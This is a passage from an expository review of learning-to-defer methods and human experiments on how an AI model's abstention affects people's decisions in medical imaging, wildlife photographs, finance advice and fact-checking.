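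Averaged over many similar cases, this loss gives each category a weight equal to its probability and "defer" a weight of *q*. The loss is lowest when each option's share is its weight divided by the total weight, 1 + *q*, so a category with probability *p* gets *p*/(1 + *q*) and "defer" gets *q*/(1 + *q*). "Defer" therefore gets the largest share exactly when *q* is greater than the probability of the most likely category, as the optimal rule requires.

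With two categories, the example above works out as follows:

| | Share for the likelier category | Share for the other category | Share for "defer" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A (*p* = 0.70, *q* = 0.60) | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.38 | Answer |
| Type B (*p* = 0.80, *q* = 0.95) | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.49 | Defer |

Mozannar and Sontag call the loss "consistent" because minimising it leads to the optimal rule, given unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any pattern. In practice, data is limited and networks can't represent every pattern. Later research found that with a restricted family of models, minimising this loss can miss a combination of model and recipient that makes no errors, even when the family contains one, as Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) describe. They prove that some newer losses avoid this problem, including when there are several recipients.

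A simpler method trains one model to classify and another to predict when the person will be right, then compares their confidence. In principle this also leads to the optimal rule, but the classifier uses some of its capacity on cases that the person will decide anyway. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases that need different dividing lines and a classifier that can draw only one straight line. If the person is excellent on one group, the classifier should fit the other. On 200 artificial datasets of this kind, joint training beat the simpler method by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The gain appeared only when joint training gave the classifier no reward for learning cases the person had got right; with that reward, the two methods performed alike.

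Joint training can also need less data. In a test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, the team reached 70.1% accuracy with joint training and 62.3% with separate models, using 2,000 training images in each case.

### Results with recorded decisions

In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag used real human labels from CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which online workers had classified the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with about 50 labels per image. The workers had finished before the study, and no model had deferred any images to them. For each image, the researchers drew one recorded label at random to stand for the recipient's decision. They used half the images to learn about the workers' errors and the other half for testing.

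| Method | Coverage | Model's accuracy on the images it answered | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person labels every image | 0% | – | 95.2% |
| Separate models, compared by confidence | 79.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Joint loss, learning deferral in a second step | 60.8% | 98.1% | 96.0% |
| Joint loss, with the person's errors estimated on the other training images | 51.7% | 99.2% | 96.3% |

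The best method made the team about one percentage point more accurate than the person alone while halving the number of images the person had to label. The separate models saved much more work and left accuracy roughly unchanged.

The averages also imply that the workers were right on only about 93% of the images that the best method deferred, compared with 95.2% of all images. Using the overall figure for the deferred images would give a predicted team accuracy of about 97.3%, overstating the gain by a factor of about two.

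The best-known medical simulation is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed it to work with a diagnostic model that a hospital already has (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*). CoDoC uses the model's confidence score for each past patient, the clinicians' decision and whether the patient had the disease to learn at which scores the clinicians have been more reliable than the model.

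In Britain, two readers examine each screening mammogram, and disagreements go to arbitration. On records from a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than this procedure at the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays, it reduced false positives by 5–15% at the same rate of missed disease for three of the five commercial models tested.

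In both applications, clinicians had made their decisions earlier, without CoDoC. Google DeepMind (2023), which developed the system with Google Research, describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The calculation gives each deferred mammogram the result it had already received under the ordinary procedure. If CoDoC had been running, the readers would have seen a smaller, harder set of images and known that a model had deferred them. Experiments have found that such knowledge can change people's decisions. If the deferred mammograms take longer to read than the rest, the 66% reduction in workload would save readers less than 66% of their time.

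CoDoC is easy to add to an existing model because it needs only the model's score, but it can't distinguish between cases with the same score. It would solve the type A and type B problem above because the two types have different scores, 0.7 and 0.8. If the model were right on 75% of both types and scored them all at 0.75, CoDoC would have to treat them alike. A method that also uses the image might still tell them apart.

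Sometimes a simple confidence threshold is enough. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* examined acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, on chest X-rays. Physicians alone were right on 80.8% of the images and the model alone on 84.7%. Accuracy was 86.9% when the model went first and deferred to a physician if uncertain, and 82.4% when the physician went first and turned to the model if uncertain. These combined results were calculated from separate readings by physicians, who did not receive any cases deferred by the model. The 95% confidence intervals for the model alone (80.6–88.7%) and the model with deferral (83.5–90.3%) overlap substantially, so the gain from deferral is uncertain.

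People and models seem most likely to complement each other when they are good at different things. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the severe scarring of late liver disease, and the model was better at recognising early scarring. The combined system reduced the number of cases needing a radiologist's assessment by 74–92%. That range comes from test sets, not from a clinic where radiologists were receiving deferred cases.

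These accuracy figures don't measure how the team treats different groups. Mozannar and Sontag simulated moderators looking for hate speech and offensive language on Twitter, and measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The difference was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. When a system chose between the model and the moderator by comparing their confidence, the difference rose to 0.449. A team can be unfair even when the person receiving the deferred cases is fair, so the organisation has to measure the combined decisions.

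### Learning what each recipient is good at

To apply the rule, a hospital needs past decisions from its own clinicians on cases where the right answer later became known. Suppose a clinician decided 100 type A cases and got 60 right. The 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so her true accuracy could be almost as high as the model's 70%. With 400 cases the margin falls to about 5 points, but the hospital would need 400 for each clinician on each kind of case.

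Pooling the records of many clinicians provides more data, and Madras and colleagues suggest it because people tend to make similar mistakes. But pooling can hide the differences between clinicians that make deferral useful. If one doctor is right on 50% of a certain kind of case and another on 90%, their average is 70%. A model that is right on 75% of these cases would then never defer them, although it should always defer them to the second doctor.

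*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) aims to reduce the number of labels needed by training one system on a whole group of experts. The system summarises each person's record from a small sample of decisions and predicts which other cases that person would get right. On CIFAR-10, the smallest sample was 20 images per expert. But the ten experts were simulated, and each was always right on eight of the ten categories and always wrong on the other two. Twenty images, two from each category, are enough to reveal this pattern. A CIFAR-10H worker who is right on 95% of images would make about one mistake in 20, which gives very little information about where the worker's other mistakes would be.

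When several recipients are available, the system also has to choose among them. Mao and colleagues give each recipient a cost for each case, which can include both the chance of an error and the expense of asking. Suppose an error costs 1, a trainee's time costs 0.03 and a specialist's time costs 0.15:

| | Model | Trainee | Specialist | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case: chance of error | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 | |
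| Ordinary case: total cost | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 | Trainee |
| Difficult case: chance of error | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | |
| Difficult case: total cost | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.25 | Specialist |

The specialist is the most accurate on both cases but is worth the extra expense only on the difficult one.

### When people have limited time

The rule *q* > *p* may select more cases than people can handle. If they can take only a fixed share, the system should rank cases by *q* − *p*, the recipient's advantage over the model, and defer from the top of the list until that share is filled. Each deferral uses an equal part of the share, so the share should go to the cases where a person prevents the most errors. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *To Ask or Not to Ask*.

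Those need not be the hardest cases for the model. Suppose there is also a type C, on which the model is right 50% of the time and the person 55%. Deferring 100 type C cases prevents about 5 errors, while deferring 100 type B cases prevents about 15. A reader with time for 100 cases should therefore get type B, even though the model is much less confident on type C.

A better estimate of uncertainty may also reduce the number of deferrals. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two methods of learning to defer for diagnosing fluid around the lungs. Both reached an F1 score of 0.96, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The method that took diagnostic uncertainty into account deferred 36% of patients, while the other deferred 69%.

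A limit on the average share of deferrals doesn't limit the share on any one day. A system allowed to defer 20% of cases over a year could defer 40% on a winter Monday, when an emergency department is already full. The person who receives those cases might then make more mistakes, and records from quieter days would overstate their accuracy.

### Recipients who tire, improve or go home

Standard learning to defer assumes that the person who receives a case is equally reliable from hour to hour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

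If *q* changes with time, so does the optimal rule. The system should defer a case at 9 a.m. if the radiologist is then more likely than the model to be right, but it may need to answer the same case itself at noon. Mou and colleagues built two versions of such a system. One learns a separate deferral output for each position in a work session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from case to case. Its inputs include whether the person's recent decisions were right, which is known only for deferred cases because the person never saw the others.

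They tested both on CIFAR-10 with simulated recipients whose accuracy followed that of three real CIFAR-10H workers over their sessions. For the worker whose accuracy fell most sharply, the recurrent version raised team accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. For the other two, it rose from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%.

Mou and colleagues then replaced the simulated answers with the 200 answers each worker had given, in the original order. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. The workers had given these answers years earlier, with no system deferring to them, and the system had learned from an accuracy curve based on the same 200 answers. The replay therefore tests whether the gain persists when people find some images harder than others. It can't show that a worker whose accuracy fell late in one session would show the same drop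 in the next.

Most of the gain came from knowing when the person usually makes more mistakes. Withholding all feedback about recent decisions reduced team accuracy by less than 0.4 points. Feedback helped more when the researchers simulated a worker who departed from the usual pattern. In a separate test on chest X-rays, they based the radiologist's decline on a study of fatigue but amplified it to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of the gain in that test is a poor guide to what a hospital could expect.

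A system that stops deferring to a tired person also stops learning about that person, so it may not detect when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. They also warn that an employer could use a running record of someone's mistakes for surveillance.

In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study a system that learns while it works, where the available experts can change from case to case. After each case, the system finds out only whether the option it chose was right, so when it answers a case itself, it doesn't learn what an expert would have said.

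Their algorithm gets around this by occasionally choosing at random. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, its average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule of the same simple type. The guaranteed gap shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so reducing it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many cases. The algorithm chooses at random among the possible answers as well as the available people. That may be acceptable for labelling photographs, but in a clinic some patients would get a randomly chosen diagnosis, so a hospital would have to find a safer way to explore. The system also needs prompt feedback on whether each decision was right, and a missed cancer can take years to discover.

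### The information that deferral discards

Even if *p* and *q* are estimated perfectly, the person decides deferred cases without the model's evidence. These cases are often hard, and the person could use some help with them.

Pugnana and colleagues construct an example in which choosing between the two is useless. There are four equally common diagnoses. The model sees only the patient's vital signs, and the doctor knows only the patient's medical history:

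| | History negative | History positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Vital signs normal** | Diagnosis 1 | Diagnosis 3 |
| **Vital signs abnormal** | Diagnosis 2 | Diagnosis 4 |

The vital signs narrow the diagnosis to one row, leaving the model with two equally likely options, so it is right half the time. The history narrows the diagnosis to one column, so the doctor is also right half the time. Team accuracy is therefore 50% whichever cases the system defers, although anyone who knew both the vital signs and the history would be right every time.

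Few doctors would decide without looking at the vital signs, so the example shows only that the loss can occur. A milder version is easier to imagine. Suppose a doctor is right on 70% of a group of cases and the model on 65%. The rule defers them all, which gives 70%. But suppose the doctor is sure on half of these cases and right on 90% of them, while on the other half she is guessing between two diagnoses and right on 50%. If the model is right on 65% of each half, she could follow her own judgement when sure and the model when unsure, and be right on 77.5%. Deferral misses this gain because the system chooses who decides before the doctor has looked at the case and knows whether she is sure.

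One reason to withhold the prediction anyway is that a person who sees a wrong prediction may follow it, and predictions on deferred cases can be especially poor. The version of joint training that did best on the artificial datasets did not reward the classifier for learning the cases that the person handled well, so its predictions on those cases could be worthless.

Pugnana and colleagues propose asking the person for information instead of a decision. In their method, learning to ask, a basic model handles most cases. For the others, a person supplies information such as a test result, a written note or an opinion with a confidence rating, and a second model combines it with the original data. In the example of the four diagnoses, the doctor would report the history and the second model would be right every time. In tests with synthetic and real expert data, learning to ask did better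 than learning to defer when the person's feedback was richer than a bare prediction. The method requires past cases in which people recorded that kind of feedback. It also gives the final decision to a model, which may be unacceptable where the law requires, or the patient expects, a doctor to make it.

Banerjee and colleagues propose the opposite arrangement, called learning to guide. The person decides every case, and the model supplies guidance instead of an answer to accept or reject. The doctor in the example would learn that the vital signs were abnormal and could combine that with the history herself. Recorded decisions can't show how well this works, because the people who made them had no such guidance.

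## Experiments in which people decide the withheld cases

Researchers can test whether knowing about an abstention changes people's decisions only by giving them withheld cases and varying what they are told about the abstention. Few have done so, and their experiments differ in task, participants and baseline.

### Four messages about the same kind of photograph

Bondi and colleagues used a model that predicts whether a wildlife-camera photograph from the Serengeti contains an animal. It scores each photograph from 0 to 1 and defers to a person when the score falls within a set range. The researchers chose the range so that people would get about 1% of the photographs. They estimated that a conservation team collecting 109,000 photographs a month would need at most three hours to review the deferred ones, compared with 302 hours to review them all.

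The researchers recruited 198 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants practised on ten photographs, nine of which the model had classified correctly, and then judged 80 more. The model had deferred on all 80, but the researchers did not tell participants that it had deferred on every one. Each photograph came with one of four messages: no information about the model, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the note and the prediction. Everyone judged 20 photographs under each message, and the researchers matched photographs to messages at random.

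| Participants' accuracy | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

The figures on the right are calculated from averages in the paper. Accuracy rose by 3 points on average when people were told about the deferral, and fell by 2.4 points when they were shown the prediction. Both differences were statistically significant.

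The photographs were hard. Participants who saw no message were right only 58% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The original volunteers' accuracy of 96.1% on all photographs was much too high to predict these results, even allowing for the volunteers' greater practice.

Bondi and colleagues believe that participants took the note as a sign of difficulty and concentrated harder. They suggest that later studies record how long people spend on each photograph, which would help test this. Participants also knew that a model would assist them and would sometimes defer, so they may have assumed that a photograph without a note was easy for the model, and looked at it less carefully. Part of the 3.5-point gain from the note would then reflect careless judgements of the unmarked photographs. The experiment had no group that worked without a model, so its results cannot separate the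 two explanations.

The gain is also small relative to the whole test set. The model deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 photographs, and raising accuracy on those by 3.5 percentage points would correct about 45 labels. The model makes more than 3,000 errors on the photographs it labels itself. A message matters more in a system that withholds a larger share of its predictions.

### Why showing the prediction lowered accuracy

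Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 photographs from the deferred ones, not at random but in equal numbers of four kinds: animals the model had detected, animals it had missed, empty scenes it had labelled correctly and empty scenes it had labelled as containing an animal. Half the photographs therefore contained an animal, so nobody could score above 50% by always giving the same answer. The model was also right on half, which gave the researchers enough right and wrong predictions to measure the effect of each.

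When the model was wrong, participants' accuracy was 41.9% if they saw only its prediction and 50.6% if they saw no message. When the model was right, seeing only the prediction raised their accuracy from about 66% to 71%. Wrong predictions therefore lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while right ones raised it by only 5.1.

This is a case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Bondi and colleagues' explanation is that people and the model found many of the same photographs difficult. Most participants already agreed with the model where it was right, so its prediction could change few answers there, whereas its wrong predictions could mislead the larger number who disagreed. This explanation is simpler than supposing that people trusted the model more when it was wrong.

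The accuracy figures fit this explanation. With no message, about 34 of every 100 judgements disagreed with the model when it was right, and about 51 disagreed when it was wrong. If seeing the prediction changed one in six of the disagreeing judgements in both cases, accuracy would rise by 5.6 points where the model is right and fall by 8.4 where it is wrong, close to the measured changes. The larger fall need not mean that participants trusted wrong predictions more than right ones. Participants did follow the model more when they were unsure, as seeing its prediction raised agreement by 11.6 points for low-confidence judgements and 4.5 points for high-confidence ones.

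The size of the harm therefore depends on how often the model is right on the withheld cases. It was right on 57.7% of all 1,297 deferred photographs, not 50%. If the gains and losses stayed the same, showing the prediction would do about 0.7 points of harm on that set, compared with about 1.8 in the experiment. Showing it would help if the model was right on more than about 63% of the withheld photographs. The results of a fact-checking experiment, described in the next section, support showing the prediction.

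The 57.7% is also the recipient's break-even accuracy. Adjusted to the same mix of photographs, participants who saw no message would be right on about 60%, barely above that. If the note still added 3.5 points, it would more than double participants' lead over the model.

Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photographs took the same survey. Both did better when they knew about the deferral, but their other results differed somewhat from the main pattern. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the specific effects to hold across datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

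### Clinicians who saw only some of the predictions

In the wildlife experiment, people saw no output from the model when its prediction was hidden. Medical models often make several predictions about the same patient and may have low confidence in only one. Jabbour and colleagues studied this partial abstention with their 259 clinicians. The figures here come from the 2026 revision of their paper.

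The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or a combination of them. At least four physicians had established each patient's correct diagnoses from the full records. For each patient, participating clinicians read the history, test results and chest X-ray, rated the likelihood of each condition, and chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 for each condition, making 135 predictions, and was right on 75% of them.

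Each clinician decided nine cases, the first three without a model. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see only some. When a prediction was withheld, the screen read "the model defers to you". Before starting, the clinicians who would see only some predictions had to answer a question correctly to confirm they understood that an abstention gave no information about whether the patient had the condition.

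Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses, rather than a confidence score, to choose which 28 predictions to withhold. The model was right on only about 10% of these, and on 91% of the other 107, which everyone with the model saw. No real system could separate its mistakes this well without knowing the answers. The researchers did this to study how people respond to an abstention without a poor withholding rule confusing the result. It also gives withholding its best chance of helping, because almost every hidden prediction would have misled the clinician.

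For the 28 predictions, the results were:

| | No model | Predictions shown (about 90% wrong) | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments, among patients who did not need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False diagnoses, among patients without the condition | 28% | 44% | 21% |
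| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Seeing the wrong predictions lowered clinicians' treatment accuracy by 12 points, a large automation bias among people trained for the task. Withholding those predictions recovered 5 of the 12 points. Unneeded treatments returned to the unaided level, but clinicians who knew that the model had abstained left patients who needed treatment untreated as often as those who had seen a wrong prediction.

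The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the difference in treatment accuracy between 62% and 55% was not. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval around the 55% runs from 40% to 69%. Jabbour and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect changes in diagnostic accuracy, which recovered almost completely. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, but not significantly. Clinicians thus seem to have become more reluctant to diagnose or treat a condition when the model abstained on it, though the evidence for diagnosis is weak.

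Withholding the misleading predictions still led to the highest treatment accuracy when all the predictions are counted. On the 107 predictions that were mostly right, accuracy was 76% without the model, 81% for clinicians who saw everything and 83% for the withholding group. Weighting both sets of predictions by their size gives an overall accuracy of about 73% without the model, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the misleading ones withheld. A hospital choosing between the two versions would have good reason to prefer the one that abstains. But a less accurate withholding rule would shrink the gain by also hiding some of the correct predictions that helped clinicians.

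### Was it the abstention, or the order of the cases?

Random assignment makes it fair to compare the two groups that used the model. The comparison with unaided decisions is weaker because the unaided cases always came first. By the fourth patient, clinicians might have been tired, hurried or more used to the task. The median clinician finished all nine cases in about 20 minutes.

The rise in missed treatments depends on this weaker comparison. The rate was 41% in one group and 42% in the other, and both groups had decided their unaided cases earlier. If clinicians became less willing to treat as the survey went on, missed treatments could have risen without any effect from the abstention message. That change should also have reduced unneeded treatments, but they stayed at about 40% in the withholding group. False diagnoses did fall, from 28% to 21%. These results neither confirm nor rule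 out an order effect. Giving a third group nine cases without any model would have measured it directly.

Jabbour and colleagues see two ways the abstention could have caused the missed treatments, if it did. One is that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction about a condition to mean that the patient did not have it. They had to answer a question about this correctly before they could continue, but that does not prove that they kept the point in mind while looking at a patient.

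The other possibility is availability bias, the tendency to judge something likely because it comes to mind easily. Suppose a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, and the model gives heart failure a high score but abstains on pneumonia. Because the screen shows heart failure, which explains the patient's breathlessness, the clinician may prescribe a diuretic and not consider antibiotics. This could happen only when some predictions remain visible, whereas a clinician could misinterpret an abstention even if the model withheld every prediction.

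Clinicians also found the cases harder when the model abstained. On a four-point scale, their average difficulty rating was 1.17 without a model, 1.20 with all predictions and 1.27 with some withheld. Participants in the wildlife experiment may have concentrated harder because the cases seemed difficult, but the clinicians' higher ratings did not come with better decisions.

### Differences between users

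The message may affect clinicians differently depending on whether they have used a clinical decision support tool before. Among the 181 who said they had never used one, missed treatments rose from 30% without the model to 43% when it abstained. Among the 78 who had, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%. One possible explanation is that experience teaches people what an abstention means.

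Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance because the study was too small to compare subgroups. Clinicians with experience of such tools were also older, more often men and more often physicians, and any of these factors could explain the differences. The survey asked about decision support tools in general, which can include simple alerts as well as AI. The gap between the groups was also much smaller for missed diagnoses, which rose by 8 points among clinicians without experience and 5 among those with it.

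The clinicians' training made little difference to this effect. Missed treatments rose by 10 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 11 among physicians. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18 points of accuracy when they saw wrong predictions, compared with 10 for physicians, and regained more when the model withheld those predictions.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) mainly studied how the effects of abstention differ between users. They asked 455 people to make eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. One group received advice every time. The other group saw "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the middle four. Both groups received advice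 on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

Of the 455 people, 115 rated their own financial skill highly. In this group, 53.3% of the final recommendations led to a switch if the AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among the other 340, the rate was 68.1% with abstention and 73.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The contrast between confident and less confident users was statistically significant. People's actual accuracy did not predict their response.

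Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort, since the confident users found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes abstained. By their own estimate, though, lower mental effort explains only 2.3 of the 15 points. The choice of comparison may also have favoured abstention. Each problem had two equally good options. When the AI withheld advice from one group, it advised the other group to choose a good option they had not picked, even if they had already picked the other good one. Some confident users may have grown tired of such advice, although the researchers found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance.

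The experiment shows that abstention can change how people use the predictions they still receive, though it does not show how well people decide the withheld cases. The break-even calculation assumes that withholding some predictions has no effect on errors in the remaining cases. This is true if the model decides those cases itself, but when a person makes every final decision, as the clinicians did, abstention can change the results on answered cases too.

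### When most of the withheld cases belong to one category

A withholding rule also determines what mix of cases people get. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, examined how uneven that mix can become and how it affects people's judgement. A model tends to be less confident about categories with few training examples, so a rule that withholds low-confidence predictions will withhold them more often for those categories.

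The study compared three rules for withholding predictions: an ordinary confidence threshold, a comparison of the model's confidence with the person's expected accuracy, and a more recent method of learning to defer. One dataset contained chest X-rays, of which about 3% in the training set showed a collapsed lung. When the rules withheld predictions on 10% of all images, they withheld them on 38% to 48% of the images with a collapsed lung. If the condition was as common in the test images as in training, roughly 12% to 15% of the images passed to the person would show it, four or five times the usual share.

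Pesenti and colleagues made the mix of withheld cases more extreme in other datasets by removing examples of one category only from the training data. In a set of galaxy photographs, that category's share of the withheld images rose from about half to about 90% under two of the rules and from 46% to 67% under the third. A hospital could face a similar mismatch between training data and new cases if a disease that was rare when it trained its model later became common.

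They then asked people to classify withheld galaxy photographs as smooth or non-smooth. Smooth galaxies fade gradually from the centre, while non-smooth ones have visible features such as spiral arms. The researchers recruited 300 people and kept the results of 226, excluding anyone who had left the browser tab more than once. They told everyone that a model had deferred the 150 photographs they were about to see, but didn't tell them which answers were right. They randomly assigned each person to a set that was evenly mixed, 90% smooth or 90% non-smooth, and drew every set from the same pool.

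| Set of photographs | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth, half non-smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

(The figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.) People were less accurate on whichever kind of galaxy they saw more often. The average of their accuracies on the two kinds was nearly the same in every group (75%, 74% and 72%), so they had not become much worse at telling the galaxies apart. But they had become more willing to give the less common answer, which lowered their overall accuracy by about 10 points because it led to mistakes on the more common kind.

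The galaxy participants became better at recognising the rare kind, whereas people doing many other visual searches, such as airport screeners and radiologists, tend to miss rare targets. Psychologists call that tendency the prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that a test-taker's effect explains the galaxy result. Students who have answered "B" several times in a row may start to doubt themselves and choose another answer, because they expect the right answers to vary. Someone who expects a mixture of galaxies may likewise start to doubt a long series of smooth ones.

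The overall answers fit this, as people whose set was 90% smooth behaved as though the two kinds should be closer to equal in number. They answered "smooth" for only about 57% of the photographs. They would have done so for about 67% if they had judged each kind as accurately as the group with the even mix did.

Pesenti and colleagues also found that, in the uneven sets, an answer that differed from the previous one was less likely to be right when it ended a long run of identical answers. They consider this evidence for the test-taker's effect, but it could occur even if people ignored such runs. In the set that was 90% smooth, "smooth" answers were right about 98% of the time and "non-smooth" answers only about 20%. Because "smooth" was the more common answer, a long run was more likely to consist of it, and the answer that ended such a run was then "non-smooth", which was usually wrong.

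Contrast could also explain the result. After dozens of smooth galaxies, one with a faint irregularity may look non-smooth by comparison. An experimenter could test this by telling participants the true proportions in advance. That should correct a false expectation but might leave the contrast unchanged. Pesenti and colleagues propose similarly warning real recipients that the withheld cases may be unevenly spread across categories.

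Whatever the cause, a person's accuracy on a case depended on which other cases the system sent. Learning-to-defer methods usually assume that it depends only on the case itself. Suppose a model would be right on 70% of the withheld galaxies. Records from people who saw a set that was half smooth would suggest that they could do better, at 75%, but the same people would do worse than the model on a set that was 90% smooth.

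### Why the results differ

The wildlife participants did better when they knew that the model had deferred, whereas the clinicians missed more treatments than they had unaided. These results are compatible because the baselines differ. Bondi and colleagues compared decisions on photographs with and without a note that the model had deferred, and all their participants already knew about the model. Jabbour and colleagues compared unaided decisions with decisions made after clinicians had learned about the model, seen some of its predictions and read that it had withheld others. They had no group for whom predictions were withheld without a message. The message might therefore have helped the clinicians, and the harm might have come from seeing only some of the predictions.

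The number of predictions per case could explain much of the difference. Wildlife participants who were told that the model had deferred, and saw no prediction, had only the photograph to judge from. Clinicians still saw the model's predictions for the patient's other conditions, which could draw attention away from the condition with no prediction. An experiment could test this by withholding either one prediction or all three for the same patients.

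A change in the type of error may also have gone unnoticed in the wildlife experiment, because the accuracy figures combine missed animals with false reports of animals. For example, accuracy would have risen by the same 3.5 points if the note had led to 5 more missed animals per 100 photographs with an animal and 12 fewer false reports per 100 empty ones. In that case, the participants would have become more reluctant to report an animal, much as the clinicians became more reluctant to treat.

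Expertise is a less certain explanation. People paid a flat fee to look at photographs may have had attention to spare, while clinicians might already have been concentrating as hard as they could. Clinicians also had a reason for caution that the others lacked, since antibiotics, diuretics and steroids can all cause harm. But the two specialists in the wildlife survey also did better with the note, and no experiment has given the same task to enough experts and laypeople to compare them. The task can matter even among laypeople. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, found that letting a system choose when to show its predictions, instead of showing them on request, improved accuracy on noisy photographs but not on suspicious emails.

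The order of the cases could explain some of the clinicians' missed treatments but not the wildlife result, because the wildlife participants saw all four messages throughout the session. The mix of cases also differed. Bondi and colleagues made sure that half the photographs contained an animal, and the galaxy results suggest that the same people might have made different errors if nearly all the withheld photographs had been empty.

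Each of these experiments took a single session, usually half an hour or less. A radiologist who receives withheld scans every week may learn from later results that the model abstains on many patients who turn out to be ill, and stop taking an abstention as a sign that the patient is healthy. She may also get used to the abstention message and stop concentrating harder when she sees it. A longer trial could track both changes, provided that it withheld predictions by an ordinary confidence score. Many of the withheld predictions would then be right, so clinicians would sometimes lose useful advice as well as being spared the model's mistakes.

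## Experiments that compare withholding with the alternatives

Instead of withholding a model's doubtful predictions, an organisation could show people every prediction and leave the decisions to them, let the model decide everything, or let people choose when to use it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared several of these options in an online fact-checking experiment. The figures here come from the paper's August 2026 revision.

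### The fact-checking experiment

Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Beside each statement they saw a link to a Google search and GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. GPT-4o had no internet access, and the researchers had rescaled its estimates to calibrate them. Participants saw the right answer after each judgement. They earned 35 cents for every correct judgement, plus a chance of winning $20 that increased with their accuracy.

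In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements, always with the AI's estimate on the screen. Agarwal and colleagues used the results to predict how accurate people and the AI would be under other arrangements. On 30 August they added a plan for the second stage to the trial's registration, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*. In September they tested five arrangements on 2,000 new people, who each judged eight statements under each arrangement.

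### One curve for every arrangement

A designer could show people the AI's exact estimate, a vague one or none, and could let the AI decide any range of cases, so there are too many combinations to test. Agarwal and colleagues instead measure how often people are right at each value of the AI's estimate. They call the resulting curve a sufficient statistic because, on their assumptions, a designer needs no other information about human behaviour to choose an arrangement. People's knowledge, effort and biases all affect the curve, but the designer doesn't have to separate their effects.

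The AI's own accuracy follows from its estimate of the probability that a statement is true. At 0.81, it would answer "true" and be right 81% of the time. At 0.24, it would answer "false" and be right 76% of the time.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI's accuracy if it decides | People's accuracy if they see the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
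| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its estimate was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. This is the break-even test applied at each confidence level, when the recipient can see the AI's prediction.

A designer can also use the curve to decide whether to hide the estimates. If people know only that 65% of the statements are true, the curve predicts that they will be right on about 67%. With each estimate visible, they were right on 73.5%, because they did much better on the statements with very high or very low estimates. But the curve is fairly flat between 0.33 and 0.69. Knowing whether the estimate is 0.50 or 0.57 hardly changes how well people do, so hiding the estimates in that range should reduce their accuracy only slightly.

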